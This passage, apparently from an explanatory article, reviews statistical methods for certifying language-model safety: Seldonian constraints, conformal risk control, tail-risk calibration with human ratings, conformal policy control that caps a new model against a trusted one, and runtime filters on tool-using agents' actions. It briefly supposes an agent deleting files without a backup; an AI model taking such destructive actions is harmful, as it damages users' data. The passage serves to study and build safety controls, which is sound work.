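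Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a harm score of at most zero, but this was too hard to enforce by reinforcement learning, so they limited the average score instead. The Seldonian framework allows a condition between these two, a limit on the share of harmful answers, like the hospital's limit on its share of missed tumours. Very safe answers then cannot offset harmful ones. A second constraint can set a stricter limit on severe harm, although certifying it takes thousands of labelled prompts.

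In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) limit a share of this kind during training. Their method records how much less likely the model has become to give a known safe answer to each of 5,000 prompts, and adjusts each training step so that this drop exceeds a threshold on at most 5 per cent of them. They report that it outperformed existing defences on three models, even when half the fine-tuning examples were harmful. But the limit applies to the prompts used in training, so a developer would still need a held-out test to infer the share among new prompts.

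In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) also criticise constraints on average cost, including the one in HC-RLHF. They want the new model's costs to be lower than a reference model's across the whole distribution, from the mildest answers to the worst. Their constraint is weaker than this, because it adds up how much lower the new model's costs are where it is better and ignores where it is worse. If every answer from the reference model has a cost of zero, the model in the example above scores 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 on this measure, despite its 5 per cent of very harmful answers. They acknowledge that a good score does not prove the new model is better throughout. A version that gives more weight to the worst answers reduces the problem.

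Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, limit the average of the worst ratings, for example the worst 5 per cent, and use people to calibrate the limit. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to each calibration prompt, and have people rate all of them for harm.
2. For each possible cut-off on a machine's harm score, record the worst human rating among the answers below it.
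3. Choose the highest cut-off for which an upper confidence bound on the tail average is within the limit, there and at every lower cut-off.

In use, the system gives only answers that score below the cut-off and declines if it has none. The guarantee holds even if the machine's scores match human ratings poorly, because the human ratings determine the cut-off. An inaccurate scorer leads to more refusals or more sampling. The main theorem applies only in the limit of infinite data.

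### Conformal risk control

Many recent methods for language models leave the model unchanged and adjust a setting around it, such as the score below which a system withholds a claim. A common way to choose the setting is conformal risk control, introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). It needs n labelled cases and a setting λ, where higher values are more cautious. Each case has a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as λ rises. The method picks the lowest λ for which

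(sum of the n losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. The added 1 stands for the worst possible loss on that case. Suppose the user knew the next case's true loss too, and picked the lowest λ that kept the average of all n + 1 losses within α. Each of those cases was equally likely to be the next one, so the expected loss on the next case would be at most α. Replacing its true loss with 1 can only raise the chosen λ or leave it the same, and a higher λ never increases the loss.

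With 999 cases and α at 1 per cent, conformal risk control accepts a setting with up to nine harms, since (9 + 1)/1,000 = 0.01. The exact binomial test, with δ at 5 per cent and a setting chosen in advance, allows only four. Conformal risk control is more permissive because its guarantee covers only the average over all the calibration sets and new cases that might arise.

The method also requires a fully cautious setting whose loss never exceeds α. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) states this condition explicitly when it applies the method to controllers built from written requirements. A chatbot can usually meet the condition by refusing to answer, provided refusal is harmless.

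Conformal risk control also requires the loss to move in only one direction as the threshold changes. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, uses this method for hallucinations. It controls omissions with two settings instead of one, so it uses fixed-sequence testing for them. *IntroConformal* (2026) filters false claims from the output of models that describe images. Removing a true claim raises the share of false claims among those that remain, so a stricter filter can increase the loss. *IntroConformal* uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the loss at each threshold, much as a safety test would. Because it then picks among many thresholds, testing each at a limit of 0.1 guarantees only that the risk is at most 0.17.

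### Keeping a new model close to a trusted one

Prinster and colleagues extend conformal risk control from filters to the model's own behaviour. Their method, conformal policy control, starts with a trusted model whose risk is already acceptable and a new model that performs better but may be unsafe. It combines them by capping how much more likely any answer can become:

combined probability ∝ min(new probability, β × trusted probability)

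Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and only C is harmful. The table shows the effect of setting β to 2.

| Answer | Trusted model | New model | Capped value | Combined model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 90% | 20% | 0.20 | 50% |
| B | 9% | 30% | 0.18 | 45% |
| C | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 5% |

The new model gives the harmful answer half the time, and the combined model gives it 5 per cent of the time. The combined model matches the trusted model when β is very small and the new model when β is very large. The system can produce the combined model's answers by drawing from the new model and rejecting some draws. Here it would keep every A, 60 per cent of Bs and 4 per cent of Cs, so it would need 2.5 draws per answer on average.

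To choose β, the method reweights labelled answers from the trusted model by importance sampling. It raises β from a low value and stops before the estimated risk, plus an allowance for the next case, exceeds α. The resulting guarantee is

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much β would change if one case were replaced. The theorem assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the experiments approximated them.

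The experiments on language models cover only part of the method's scope. In one, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered medical questions and a filter removed doubtful claims. The share of false claims stayed at or below the target at every level tested, and the filter kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives did. This experiment tested a related extension of conformal risk control, not the combined model. Another experiment tested the combined model on a task where a tiny language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences resembling those in biological design. Without control, over 80 per cent of its proposals soon broke the rules. Control improved the results at tolerances above 60 per cent, which are far too lenient for harmful answers.

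### Average risk and high probability

An algorithm can meet a limit on average risk but fail a Seldonian constraint, or the reverse. Suppose 100 companies each run one of two algorithms on their own data, and the limit on harmful answers is 5 per cent.

| Algorithm | Harm rates of the 100 models | Average | Models over the limit |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| First | 1% in 90 models, 40% in 10 | 4.9% | 10 |
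| Second | 4.9% in 96 models, 60% in 4 | 7.1% | 4 |

The first algorithm keeps average risk below 5 per cent but violates a behavioural constraint with δ at 5 per cent. The second satisfies the behavioural constraint, but its average risk is too high. Neither guarantee implies the other, even when both are set at 5 per cent.

A user can convert a limit on average risk into a behavioural constraint, or the reverse, but the converted guarantee is weaker. If average risk is at most 0.25 per cent, at most 5 per cent of models can have a harm rate above 5 per cent, because a larger share would push the average above 0.25 per cent. In the other direction, a behavioural constraint that allows at most 5 per cent of models to have a harm rate above 5 per cent ensures only that average risk is below 10 per cent.

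Prinster and colleagues consider average risk the natural measure for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population. That is reasonable for someone who recalibrates many systems and bears the total harm. A hospital that deploys one model for years has more reason to want the high-probability guarantee, because it draws its calibration data only once, and good results elsewhere do not help its patients if that draw was unlucky.

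### Models trained by someone else

Another difference, according to Prinster and colleagues, is that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but "cannot regulate an existing solution trained by some third-party algorithm". This is true of the safety test, which accepts or rejects a model without changing it.

The test works on a pretrained model if the model was not trained on the safety data. It needs only the model's answers, so a hospital could test a commercial model through its ordinary interface. Conformal policy control, by contrast, needs the probability of each answer under both models, which a commercial provider may not disclose. If the provider updates its model, the old test result does not cover the new version.

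The statement is too strong as a claim about the whole framework, because a solution can be any rule for producing answers, including someone else's model combined with a filter or a cap. A Seldonian algorithm could choose β on the candidate data, test the combined model on the safety data, and fall back on the trusted model if the test fails. This would regulate the new model with a high-probability guarantee. If the test reused the trusted model's labelled answers, the cap would also help by limiting the importance weights. In the example above, it keeps every weight at or below 5, while C would have a weight of 50 without it. A safety test can also check conformal policy control's assumption that the trusted model's risk is acceptable.

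*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) similarly regulates other people's models, in this case language-model agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. Engineers choose a few yes-or-no facts that describe the state of a task, and the method learns from logs how actions change them. It then builds a filter on the agent's actions that keeps the probability of an unsafe outcome during the task below a chosen ceiling. One certificate covers every agent that respects the filter. The experiments built a filter from a scripted agent's logs and applied it to that agent and to three open-weight language models. The chosen facts have to capture whatever makes an action dangerous. For example, deleting a file might be harmless only when a backup exists. If no fact records the backup, logs from an agent that always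 made backups would make deletion look safe for an agent that doesn't make them.
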